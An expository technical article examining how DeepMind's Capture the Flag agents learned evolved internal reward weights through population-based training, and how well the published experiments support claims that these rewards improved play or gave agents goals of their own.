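# Learned internal reward functions in population-based training of game agents

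## Two levels of training and the question they raise

A reward function scores what happens to a learning program, and training pushes the program towards higher scores. Engineers usually write the function by hand and keep it fixed while the program learns. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a system in which the reward function also changed. They trained thirty programs, called agents, together at Capture the Flag, a team video game. Each agent learned from its own weighting of game events, such as picking up a flag, while a slower, evolution-like process copied and altered the weightings according to which agents won. In 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and was trained in a "league" of agents with differing objectives.

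The Capture the Flag agents won more often than strong human players, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated humans. DeepMind also described the agents as having goals and motivations of their own, but it is much less clear that the training methods justify this description.

### The two games

Capture the Flag is a mode of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. DeepMind toned down the violence and kept the mechanics. Each of two teams has a base and a flag. To score a capture, a player touches the flag in the opposing base, carries it home and runs into their own flag, which must be in its place. Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag they were carrying and returns to base after a delay. The dropped flag stays where it fell until a player on the team that owns it touches it, which returns it to base, or an opponent picks it up again. The team with more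 captures after five minutes wins, so tags and pick-ups affect the result only by leading to captures or preventing them. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes training in which agents played two against two on maps that varied from match to match. The agents chose an action fifteen times a second, or 4,500 times in a match.

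Competitive StarCraft II is usually played between two players, who each begin with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, soldiers and new technology. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and have to send scouts to learn what the opponent is doing. A player wins by destroying all the opponent's buildings, or when the opponent leaves. According to *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), the game ends in a draw if neither side builds, destroys or gathers anything for about six minutes. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), who introduced the game as a research environment in *StarCraft II*, report that matches last from a few minutes to an hour. AlphaStar's matches typically lasted about ten minutes and involved thousands of actions. The consequences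 of an early decision about which units to build may not appear until the armies meet. Because strategies beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, no single plan is best against everyone.

### Rewards, returns and the trouble with a single result

At each step of a game the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on its screen, and selects an action. The policy is the trained neural network that turns observations into actions. After each step the agent also receives a reward, which is just a number and is often zero. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it can expect a larger return, meaning the total of the rewards still to come. Most systems shrink distant rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, applied once for every step of delay:

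return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 after two steps or a reward of 3 after ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the near reward is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 and the distant one 0.9¹⁰ × 3 ≈ 1.05, so training favours waiting. With a factor of 0.8, the values become 0.64 and 0.32, and training favours the near reward. Two agents with identical rewards can therefore learn different policies if their discount factors differ. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives two reasons for discounting: it makes the agent prioritise more immediate rewards, and it allows for uncertainty in the model.

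The obvious reward for a competitive game is the result, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This win signal is the quantity the designers want to raise, but it has two defects as a reward, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes for tasks that give a reward only on success. All failed attempts receive the same total, so the learner cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. When an attempt succeeds, the learner still has to work out which actions led to the success. In Capture the Flag, that means dividing credit for one result among 4,500 actions. The problem is worse for beginners, because two teams that never complete a capture draw 0–0, and a draw gives no reward.

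Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents against copies of themselves with the match result as their only game reward. These agents showed "no learning", which the researchers attributed to a signal that was too sparse and too delayed. The discount may also have contributed. The paper's training details give a single factor of 0.99 per step. At fifteen steps a second, this cuts the value of a reward to 22% after ten seconds and to roughly one part in 8,500 after a minute. At the start of a match, a win five minutes away is worth about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of its full value. If the result-only agents also used that factor, winning had almost no weight in their training before the last half-minute of play, and their failure is evidence about the combination of sparse rewards and heavy discounting.

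By comparison, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaStar using the match result as a reward, with no discount, "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". But before any reinforcement learning, their agents learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games, and the researchers found this human data critical to good performance.

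The common remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards for intermediate events, such as picking up a flag, so that the learner gets feedback before the match ends. The learner may then pursue these rewards at the expense of winning. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take them and lose the game.

StarCraft II already has a candidate for such a reward, the "Blizzard score", which adds up a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Vinyals and colleagues offered it to researchers alongside the win, tie or loss, which they called "the real reward that we care about". The score gives feedback throughout the match, and they reported that it correlates "to some extent" with winning. But because it counts resources, a player could raise it by mining steadily and never attacking. Someone has to decide how much each event should count, and poor choices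 produce an agent that is good at something other than winning.

### How population-based training works

Engineers can avoid guessing by trying many settings at once and keeping those that work. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to do this for hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a network learns, such as the size of each adjustment to it. Engineers had normally either trained many networks side by side and picked the best, or trained them one after another and learned from each. Population-based training (PBT) searches for good settings within a single round of training.

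Many agents train at the same time, each with its own settings. When an agent has trained long enough for learning to show (between one and ten million steps in the 2017 game experiments), the method compares its performance with that of the others. In one version, an agent in the bottom fifth of the population replaces its network and settings with those of an agent drawn at random from the top fifth. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and resumes training. This cycle repeats until training ends. An agent that copies another inherits learned skill as well as settings, whereas in biological evolution offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

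The measure that determines which agents copy which others can differ from the quantity that training increases. Jaderberg and colleagues presented this as an advantage, because a network often cannot train directly on the measure people care about. They added only that the measure and the training quantity "ought to be correlated".

In their toy example, two workers try to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), which peaks at 1.2 when x and y are both zero. Both start at x = y = 0.9 without access to the formula. One can only climb 1.2 − x² and the other only 1.2 − y². Left alone, each worker brings one coordinate to zero, leaves the other unchanged, and stalls at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. Under PBT, the weaker worker copies the better one's position every four steps and makes a small random change to the direction of its own updates. The pair then reaches the true peak, although neither trained on the true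 function. Most of the gain came from the copying and only a little from the random changes, and the researchers saw a similar pattern in their experiments on real problems.

A known weakness of PBT is that it is greedy. It rewards whatever performs best at the moment of comparison, even if a slower starter would have done better in the end. Jaderberg and colleagues found in 2017 that populations of ten or fewer could get stuck for this reason, and that twenty to forty agents gave strong and consistent improvements. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) argues that greed leaves PBT behind a good hand-tuned schedule by the end of training. This does not always hold, since PBT slightly beat a heavily tuned baseline in the 2017 translation experiment (22.65 against 22.30 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality). The Capture the Flag team also listed greediness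 among the limitations of their own system.

In 2018, that team added the reward to the settings that PBT alters. Each agent had its own internal reward, separate from the win signal and built from a table of event weights that set how much each game event was worth. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning changed each agent's policy to earn more internal reward. In the slower outer loop, PBT changed the internal rewards and the other settings according to which agents won. Winning therefore affected the policies only indirectly, by determining which agents and weights survived.

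### What "internal goals" could mean

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the blog post that accompanied the work's publication in *Science*, says that the learned reward signal allows agents to "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag". DeepMind's January 2019 post *AlphaStar* uses similar language. Each agent in the league has "its own learning objective", which can include "internal motivations that bias how the agent plays". For example, one agent might have to beat a whole range of opponents while building more of a particular unit. The 2018 paper more soberly describes the internal reward as "a proxy for winning".

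The "reward hypothesis" in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook gives researchers in this field a reason to talk of rewards as goals. *3.2 Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on the textbook, gives the hypothesis as the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. On this view, changing an agent's reward changes its goal. That is a reasonable enough way to talk about setting a task, but it does not follow that the trained network aims at the reward.

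The difficulty is easy to miss because people use the word "objective" for three different things. It can mean the criterion the outer loop uses to select agents, which in Capture the Flag was the probability of winning. It can mean the reward that trains the policy, in this case the weighted sum of flags, tags and other events. Or it can mean a goal of the policy itself, represented in the network and steering its actions even outside training. "Agent-held objective" here means a goal of this third kind.

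The selection criterion and the training reward are both written in the code. The event weights change during training, but an engineer can print them out at any moment. Nobody writes an agent-held objective into a program, so a claim that an agent has one needs evidence from the agent's behaviour or the workings of its network.

An agent whose event weights put a high value on picking up the opposing flag might head for the opposing base as soon as a match begins. Its network may represent having the flag as an outcome and select routes that lead to it. But on DeepMind's indoor maps the red team's base was always red and the blue team's always blue, so the network may equally have learned to head for rooms of a certain colour. Or it may represent no outcome and have learned only a large set of responses to particular views, which together bring the agent to the flag on maps like those it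 trained on. All three would look the same in an ordinary match and earn the same internal reward. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change something that training kept constant, such as the colours of the bases.

In the 2018 paper, Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether 200 facts about the state of the game, such as whether the agent had the flag, could be read from the network's internal activity, and many could. They also found a single neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This is good evidence that the network registers the event, but it leaves open whether the policy is trying to bring the event about.

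## How the Capture the Flag agents' internal rewards were built and evolved

Event weights are easier to examine than the activity of a network, because each agent's internal reward came from a table of just thirteen numbers. Jaderberg and colleagues named their agent FTW, short for "For The Win". It saw the match as images of 84 by 84 pixels and chose among 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. Whenever one of thirteen kinds of event took place, the game also produced a signal, ρ, that identified the event. The network did not receive this signal directly. The agent's table, w, converted it into a reward:

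rₜ = w(ρₜ)

Here t is the step number. The reward was zero on steps without an event. The tables differed between agents, so the same event could be worth a lot to one agent and very little to another.

### The thirteen events

The table below lists the events from the point of view of the agent that receives the reward. The researchers gave each event a fixed sign, making it either a reward or a penalty. The last column shows the default points in Quake III Arena, which they used as a hand-set reward for some of the agents they compared with FTW.

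| Event | Fixed sign | Quake default points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The agent tags an opponent who does not have the flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| A teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| A teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
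| An opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent while it does not have the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| The opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

Suppose an agent picks up the flag, an opponent tags the agent on the way home, and a teammate then picks up the dropped flag and captures it. Under Quake's points, the agent gets 1 for its own pick-up and 5 for the teammate's capture, a total of 6 before discounting, with no penalty for losing the flag. If every weight in the table is 1 or −1, the agent instead gets 1 for its pick-up, −1 for being tagged, which cancels that out, and 1 each for the teammate's pick-up and capture, a total of 2.

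The events do not include winning, so a table of weights can only approximate a reward for it. The closest approximation gives all captures weights of equal size, positive for the agent's own team and negative for the opponents, and makes all the other weights negligible. Ignoring the discount, the rewards would then add up to the margin of victory. But a team leading 6–0 would earn as much for a seventh capture as a team that breaks a tie in the last few seconds, even though only the tie-breaking capture affects the result. The weights also don't depend on the score or the time remaining, so they cannot make defending worth more when a team has a narrow lead.

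The researchers chose the events and their signs, so evolution could adjust only the sizes of the weights. The table has no entry for a teammate tagging an opponent, for guarding the base or for staying close to a teammate. Agents could learn to do these things only if doing so led to events in the table. Agents also could not evolve a reward for getting tagged, because the sign for that event was fixed as negative. Such a reward might occasionally be useful, since a tagged player goes back to base and may be needed there.

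Seven of the thirteen events earn no points under Quake's default scheme, including all five that carry a negative sign. An FTW agent therefore began training with some guidance that Quake's points would not have given it, for example that conceding a capture is bad. People had decided in advance which events were good and which were bad, though they did not have to work out how good or how bad. The inner loop also received feedback throughout the match, so when Jaderberg and colleagues wrote in their blog post that the agents learned "from a single reinforcement signal per match", namely whether their team had won, they were describing only the outer loop.

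### Starting weights

The researchers set each agent's starting weights by multiplying the fixed signs by a random number, ε, between 0.1 and 10. They drew ε from a log-uniform distribution, so it was as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10.

It is unclear whether each agent drew one value of ε for its whole table or a separate value for each event. Jaderberg and colleagues state that the draws were independent for each agent, and their formula indexes the weights and signs by event but not ε, which suggests a single draw per agent. The difference affects the initial variation available to evolution.

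If a single draw sets all thirteen weights in an agent's table, the weights start at the same size, and every agent gets as much reward for picking up a flag as for capturing one. The agents then differ only in the overall scale of their rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy earns the most, so the thirty agents would start with the same priorities and could diverge only through later changes to the weights.

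With separate draws, the agents would have different priorities from the start. About half the time, two weights in the same table would differ by a factor of nearly four or more. One agent might start with 0.2 for a capture and 8 for a pick-up, while another started with the reverse. Much of evolution would then consist of selecting among the thirty initial tables.

### The two objectives

For an agent with policy π, event weights w and training settings φ, the inner loop tries to maximise

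J_inner(π | w) = E[ w(ρ₀) + γ·w(ρ₁) + γ²·w(ρ₂) + … + γᵀ·w(ρ_T) ]

and the outer loop tries to maximise

J_outer(w, φ) = P( the team of π(w, φ) wins )

In the first formula, γ is the discount factor and T is the last step of the match. E is an average over many matches, since the rewards also depend on the map, the other players and the randomness in everyone's actions. The vertical bar means that the event weights are given, and the inner loop changes only the policy.

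In the second formula, π(w, φ) is the policy that reinforcement learning produces with those weights and settings. P is the probability of winning, again averaged over maps and other players, with a coin toss to settle draws.

The inner objective alone could not be used to choose the weights. Doubling all of an agent's positive weights increases its internal reward without improving its play, so a population selected for internal reward would evolve larger weights. Larger weights raise J_outer only if they change the policy in a way that wins more matches.

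That dependence on the policy also makes J_outer hard to improve. Reinforcement learning can estimate from experience how a small change to the network would affect the internal reward, but there is no comparable way to estimate how a slightly higher weight on pick-ups would affect the win rate after thousands more training matches, so the outer loop tries changes and keeps the agents that do well.

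An agent's results also depend on the other twenty-nine agents, which are learning at the same time. Weights that produce wins against teams with poor defences may stop doing so once those teams improve. To start a training match, the system picked one agent at random and then three others, favouring those of similar skill. An agent that the first would beat two times in three was 61% as likely to be picked as one of equal skill, and an agent that the first would beat five times in six was only 14% as likely. The system then split the four into teams at random. Matches between agents of similar skill are hard to predict, so their results give more information about who is better.

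### How the discount changes what the weights mean

The formula for J_inner discounts rewards from the start of the match, but the learning update discounts them from the current step, so a reward's value depends on how far ahead it is. The researchers kept γ at 0.99 for every agent and did not let PBT change it, so a reward 100 steps ahead, or about seven seconds, always counted for 37% of its full value (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

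The table can be misleading if the discount is ignored. Suppose an agent with Quake's default points is five seconds from the opposing flag and needs another twenty seconds to carry it home. The pick-up is 75 steps away and adds 1 × 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 0.47 to the return. The capture is 375 steps away and adds 6 × 0.99³⁷⁵ ≈ 0.14. Although a capture earns six times as many points, the pick-up provides more than three-quarters of the incentive to go for the flag. The capture would need about twenty times the pick-up's weight to contribute equally.

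Once the agent has the flag, the pick-up no longer counts toward future reward. The capture is now 300 steps away and worth about 0.29, and its value rises as the agent gets closer to home. Evolution could not change γ to lengthen the agents' horizon, but it could partly offset the discount by raising the weights of events that tend to come late.

### Where the internal reward enters the network

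Internal rewards affected an agent's behavior mainly through the learning update. 1,920 processes ran matches in parallel. After every 100 steps, each process sent a record of an agent's observations, actions and internal rewards to the program that trained that agent. When 32 records had arrived, the program updated the network, making actions more or less likely depending on whether they had led to more or less reward than expected. Because the network might have changed since the match, the program also corrected for differences between the older policy and the current one.

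The expectation in this comparison comes from the network's value estimate, a separate output trained to predict the discounted total of future internal reward. If an agent has a large weight on tagging, training should make its value estimate rise when a tag is likely. The estimate also has to account for all rewards after the end of a 100-step record, so a capture twenty seconds in the future can affect the update only through the value estimate. Jaderberg and colleagues measured which parts of the image most influenced this estimate and found that it was sensitive to the flag, other players and the information displayed on the screen.

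The network also learned to predict the internal reward from sequences of three observations, as a side task. Most moments in a match bring no reward, so a random sample would have contained few sequences with one. The researchers therefore stored up to 800 sequences with a reward and 800 without, and trained on sixteen of each at a time. A side task like this is meant to help the network learn useful features of the image, in this case those that tend to come before rewarded events.

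At every step, the network took in the current image, the agent's previous action and the internal reward from the previous step. An agent that had just picked up the flag received its weight for that event and could use the number in choosing what to do next. The number could identify the event if all the weights in the agent's table were different, but would show only whether the event was good or bad if they were all the same size. Because this input is part of the policy, it remains after learning stops, which makes it harder to say what the trained agents are aiming at.

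The network did not train on internal reward alone. It had a fast part, which updated at every step, and a slow part, which updated once every five to twenty steps and predicted what the fast part would compute in the meantime. The training objective subtracted a penalty when the fast part departed from the prediction:

expected return − penalty for departing from the prediction

Other terms encouraged varied actions and trained the network on a second side task, learning to change what appeared on the screen. The overall scale of the event weights does not affect which policy earns the most reward, but it matters in training because the reward is balanced against the penalty for departing from the slow part's predictions. If an agent's weights all double, its reward counts for twice as much against the penalty, and the agent can depart further from those predictions. PBT could also alter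 this balance by changing the size of the penalty, one of the training settings it controlled.

### How agents copied and altered the weights

While the inner loop ran, the outer loop periodically compared each agent with another from the population. It estimated which would win if two copies of one agent played against two copies of the other. For this it used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other. The researchers assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. If agents i and j have ratings ψᵢ and ψⱼ, then

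P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2(ψᵢ − ψⱼ)/400))

The factor of 2 is there because each team has two copies of the same agent. A rating lead of 74 points gives a 70% chance of winning, and a lead of 200 points gives 91%.

The training matches never tested this prediction directly. The system drew four different agents for each match, so no agent played alongside a copy of itself. An agent might play well with a variety of partners but get in the way of one that behaved exactly as it did. The ratings would not show this because they measured how much an agent helped whichever team it was on. This measure fits the researchers' aim of training agents that could play with unfamiliar teammates.

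Agents' ratings also take time to separate. If most matches between beginners end 0–0, the outer loop has little basis for preferring one agent to another. Early learning would then depend heavily on the starting weights and the signs the researchers had fixed.

When a comparison led to copying, the weaker agent replaced its network, event weights and training settings with those of the stronger one. The rule for when this happened is hard to interpret. Jaderberg and colleagues write that the losing agent copied the better one if an agent's estimated win probability was "less than 70%". Taken literally, this would allow copying between agents that were almost equally good, because an agent with a 60% chance of winning is below the threshold but is still the better of the two. It would make more sense to require the better agent to have at least a 70% chance, so that the weaker agent copied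 only when it was at least 74 points behind.

If small rating differences were enough to trigger copying, chance fluctuations would decide many of the copies, and successful tables would spread quickly whether or not they were really better. A 70% requirement would slow that spread and leave more time for different tables to coexist. Under both rules, weights pass from higher-rated agents to lower-rated ones.

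After copying, the agent made random changes to what it had inherited. Each event weight had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%, as did training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the network. The exception was the interval at which the slow part of the network updated, for which the agent drew a new value at random. Only agents that had just copied another made these changes, so an agent that kept winning its comparisons kept the same table while weaker agents tried variations on it.

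If the 5% chance applied to each weight separately, all thirteen stayed the same in about half of these exploration steps (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51), and usually no more than one changed. The average was 0.65 changed weights per step.

The agent then had to play 1,000 games before it could explore again. This took 4.5 million steps, enough for roughly 1,400 updates to its network. A changed reward weight affects an agent's results only after the policy has had time to respond to it. The copied value estimate also needs time to adjust, because it still predicts rewards from the old table.

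Multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 doesn't change its sign, so these changes could never turn a reward into a penalty or the reverse. They also couldn't reduce a weight to exactly zero, though eleven reductions would bring it below a tenth of its original size. Four increases would double a weight (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), and the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture each roughly doubled over training.

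Training lasted about 450,000 games, the equivalent of more than four years of continuous play. Agents had to wait 1,000 games between explorations, so each could explore at most about 450 times. Each exploration had a 5% chance of changing a given weight, which gives a rough ceiling of 22 changes per weight. The real number was probably lower, because agents explored only after losing a comparison. A weight that started at 0.1 would need 26 increases and no decreases to reach 10, so an agent was much more likely to acquire a very different weight by copying it from an agent that had started with it.

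The random changes also have a slight downward bias. A 20% increase followed by a 20% decrease leaves a weight at 96% of its original size. After eleven of each, it would be at 64%, even without selection. A fall in a weight's absolute size is therefore weaker evidence that selection favoured the change than a proportionally equal rise.

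## What the evolved rewards changed in play, and how well this was tested

Jaderberg and colleagues published how three of the thirteen event weights changed over the 450,000 games of training. The weight on picking up the opposing flag was large early on and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both roughly doubled. Towards the end of training, the agents also spent more time defending their own base.

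The experiments give fairly good evidence that the evolved rewards, taken as a whole, made the agents stronger. They give much weaker evidence that the agents first learned to attack and that evolution then caused them to defend as well by changing their reward weights.

### The three published weights

A high early weight on pick-ups makes sense because an agent learns to reach the opposing flag long before it learns to carry one home, so the reward gives a beginner something to learn from. Once the agent captures flags regularly, the extra reward adds less and may do harm, for example by drawing the agent towards the opposing flag when its own base is under attack.

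The agents' knowledge of the game developed in a similar order. Researchers could read facts about the bases and flag pickups from the network's activity earlier in training than facts about tagging or the teammate's situation. The reward weights may have contributed to this order, but flags may also be easier to learn about.

The chart of the weights shows each one's "relative magnitude", but the researchers do not explain what the weights are relative to. If each figure is a share of the total, the fall in the pick-up weight would have raised the other two shares even if the underlying weights had not changed. The game also has separate events for tagging an opponent who has the flag and tagging one who does not, and it is unclear from the caption which of them the chart shows.

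The ten unpublished weights include the reward for capturing the flag. Without it, nobody can tell whether the evolved tables came closer to rewarding the margin of victory, which is the nearest a table could get to rewarding a win. A higher penalty for conceding would move a table toward rewarding the margin if the penalty had been smaller than the reward for capturing, and away from it if the penalty had been larger.

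### The changes in play

To measure behaviour, the researchers recorded 1,000 matches in which two copies of an agent played against two of Quake's built-in scripted bots. They cut the recordings into two-second pieces and described each step with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent was in its home base or could see its teammate. A neural network compressed each piece into 128 numbers, and a clustering method sorted the pieces into 32 groups of similar play. This let them find patterns without deciding in advance what to look for, although they still had to interpret and name the groups.

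Jaderberg and colleagues followed three of the behaviour groups through training. Agents learned early to wait in the opposing base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defence of the home base "resurges" near the end, which they describe as "in line with" the higher penalty for conceding captures. But a resurgence implies that agents had also defended earlier, when the penalty was lower.

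The three published weights do not explain why agents started or stopped following their teammates. In their blog post, Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that agents followed teammates less as they learned to cooperate "in a more complementary manner". This is plausible because two players who stay together cannot attack and defend at once. The rewards for a teammate's pick-ups and captures might also have contributed, but their weights are among the ten that the chart omits.

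The researchers saw agents wait in the opposing base only when the agents' networks had both a fast and a slow part. Agents with evolved rewards but a simpler memory did not do this, so evolved rewards alone were not enough to produce the tactic.

The agents' mix of behaviours was most like that of human players after about 200,000 games. They had already overtaken strong human players by then, at around 180,000 games according to the chart in the blog post. Their play then became less human as they continued to improve.

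### Which comparison isolates the evolved rewards

The researchers compared five kinds of agent to find out which parts of the method mattered. They trained one set on indoor maps and another on outdoor maps. Two of the five kinds learned by self-play, in which all four players in a training match were copies of the same agent. The last column of the table gives results from a simpler game called fetch, which has no opponents.

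| Agent | Training partners | Reward from the game | Memory | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Match result only | One speed | Not reported |
| Self-play with Quake points | Copies of itself | Quake default points | One speed | 9 |
| PBT with Quake points | A population | Quake default points | One speed | 14 |
| FTW without the two-speed memory | A population | Evolved event weights | One speed | 23 |
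| Full FTW agent | A population | Evolved event weights | Fast and slow | 37 |

The chart in DeepMind's blog post covers only three of these agents. The full FTW agent reached an Elo rating of nearly 1,600. Self-play with Quake points levelled off below strong human players, and self-play on the match result alone stayed near 500, the rating of an agent that acts at random. The gap between FTW and self-play with Quake points is large, but FTW also trained with a population and had a different memory, so the gap does not measure how much the evolved rewards contributed.

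The same problem affects the researchers' evidence about what the agents knew. The researchers tested whether they could tell from each agent's network that both flags were lying away from their bases. They scored 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for the self-play agent, where guessing would score 50%. Any of the three differences between the agents could account for this gap.

The useful comparison is between PBT with Quake points and FTW without the two-speed memory. Both kinds of agent trained in a population, used the same type of network, and copied stronger agents and their training settings. The only intended difference was that the first learned from Quake's points and the second from event weights that PBT could change. Jaderberg and colleagues charted win rates for all the agents, but in the text they do not give the difference for this pair and write only that combining the components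 gave superior performance.

### The fetch test

The researchers measured this difference in Fetch, a version of the game that none of the agents in the table had trained on. In each of 10,000 matches, two copies of the same agent collected flags on an indoor map they had not seen before. Agents rewarded with Quake points averaged 14 flags, the same as the scripted bots, while agents with evolved rewards averaged 23.

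The evolved rewards raised the score by 64%, compared with 56% for moving from self-play to a population and 61% for adding the two-speed memory. By this measure, the evolved rewards contributed about as much as either of the other components.

However, the result does not support the idea that evolution improved the agents by teaching them to defend. Fetch has no opponents to tag or concede a capture to, so the two events whose weights doubled never happen, and an agent that stays home to guard its flag wastes time. The researchers describe fetch as a measure of how well agents cooperate while navigating. Evolved rewards may have helped with that during training, but if so, some of the benefit probably came from weights that the chart does not show.

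Low scores in fetch may also reflect habits from the full game, such as looking for opponents to tag when there are none. Two hand-set reward weights were enough for this simple task. Agents trained only on fetch, with a fixed reward of 1 for each pick-up and each capture, averaged 30 flags with the simpler memory and 44 with the two-speed memory, compared with 23 and 37 for agents that had learned Capture the Flag with evolved rewards.

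Even the comparison between 14 and 23 flags does not separate the effect of evolution from that of the starting table. Every FTW agent started with weights on all thirteen events, including the seven that earn nothing under Quake's points, and a fixed table of 1s and −1s would have given a similar head start. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report training an agent with such a table. They showed that their way of setting rewards worked better than Quake's default points, which Quake's designers wrote to keep score for players, not to train agents, but it may not have worked better than a sensible fixed table covering the same events.

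The researchers also do not mention repeating any training runs. Playing 10,000 matches measures the trained agents' skill precisely, but training again from different random starting points could have produced stronger or weaker agents. Luck probably does not fully explain a gap of nine flags, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### The matches against people

The claim of human-level play is based on a tournament with forty people who had experience of first-person games. They played with and against agents in randomly assigned teams, were not allowed to talk, and did not know which type of agent they had been matched with. On average, a team of two people captured 16 fewer flags per match than a team of two FTW agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then with a probability of 5%. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based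 reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), the version published in *Science*, also based the claim on a tournament.

Fast reactions explain part of the agents' advantage over human players. The agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. But the researchers later trained agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players won only 21% of their matches against them.

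These results show how strong the complete system was, but not whether it needed evolved rewards to reach that level, because every learning agent in the forty-person tournament had them. To test this, a version that used Quake points instead of evolved rewards would have had to play the same people.

### Whether the weights caused the changes in play

The published weights are hard to interpret because agents copied networks, event weights and training settings together. A weight could spread through the population because it belonged to an agent that was strong for some other reason.

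The learning rate is one possible reason. The researchers drew each agent's initial learning rate at random from a range in which the highest value was 500 times the lowest. If an agent happened to start with both a good learning rate and a large weight on pick-ups, it would soon pull ahead, and other agents would copy both values. The average weight on pick-ups would then rise even if the large weight had not helped. This could explain the early part of the chart just as well as a benefit to beginners from pick-up rewards could.

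Copying is a problem when someone treats how a single reward weight changed during training as evidence that the game favoured it. It does not undermine the comparison between Quake points and evolved rewards in the same way, because agents copied one another under both schemes.

Random changes could also have produced some of the movement. The training schedule allowed an agent about 22 changes at most. If each change was equally likely to raise or lower a weight by 20%, and there was no selection, the weight would end up at least twice as large in about 14% of cases. On average, nearly two of thirteen weights would double by chance. With only ten changes, the probability falls to about 5%, or fewer than one weight in thirteen. The two doublings in the chart are therefore not strong evidence of selection by themselves, especially as the researchers chose which weights to show.

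The researchers must have trained at least four populations with evolved rewards, since they tested FTW with and without the two-speed memory on both indoor and outdoor maps. If the weight on pick-ups fell and the penalty for conceding rose in all four, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but they published only one set of curves.

Even if selection did raise the penalty for conceding, that may not explain the late increase in home defence. The agents trained against one another, so their opponents got better at capturing flags, which would have made defence more useful even with fixed reward weights. The researchers recorded behaviour only in matches against the same scripted bots, so the agents were not responding to stronger opponents in those matches. They could still have learned to defend more by facing stronger opponents in training.

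The higher reward for tagging may also explain the defence better than the penalty does. Suppose an opponent is two seconds from the agent's flag and would need another twenty seconds to carry it home. If the agent can tag the opponent in two seconds (30 steps), discounting leaves 74% of the reward (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). The capture this would prevent is 330 steps away, so discounting leaves only about 4% of the penalty. If the two weights are the same size, the tag gives the agent about twenty times as much incentive as the penalty. An agent could learn to stay near its base because it earns rewards for tagging the opponents who come there.

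An experimenter could test these explanations by taking agents from late in training, restoring the earlier penalty for conceding, and continuing to train them with everything else unchanged. If the penalty caused the defence, the agents should gradually defend less. Repeating this with the reward for tagging would show which of the two mattered more.

Another test would be to train new agents from scratch with the final reward weights. This would separate the effect of the weights from that of the skills the agents had inherited along with them. A poor result would be ambiguous because the final weights include a lower reward for pick-ups, and beginners may need a higher one. It would therefore be worth training a second group of new agents on the whole sequence of weights, changed at the same points in training as in the original run.

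Jaderberg and colleagues report neither kind of experiment, and they mention no independent replication in their 2018 paper or their blog post. They extended their methods to the full version of Quake III Arena, with professionally designed maps and other game modes, and described the initial results as competitive. But in the blog post they do not describe how the weights evolved in those games or compare them with fixed rewards.

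The researchers listed three limitations of their method: PBT's greediness, the difficulty of keeping a population diverse, and the noise in working out which actions led to later rewards. If diversity is lost, thirty agents with similar weights may all have inherited them from one ancestor, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than thirty separate results would be. Greedy selection may also partly explain the early emphasis on pick-ups, since a reward that gives agents a quick start can spread even if it does not help them later.

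## Why a reward other than winning can produce more wins

Researchers were evolving rewards for learning programs long before DeepMind's Capture the Flag work. Their research gives independent reasons to expect that an agent may win more if it trains on a reward other than winning.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They simulated a population of artificial creatures, each with two neural networks. One network chose actions and learned during the creature's life. The other evaluated the creature's situation to guide that learning. A creature inherited its evaluation network and could not change it, so only evolution could improve the evaluations. Learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of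 the simulation.

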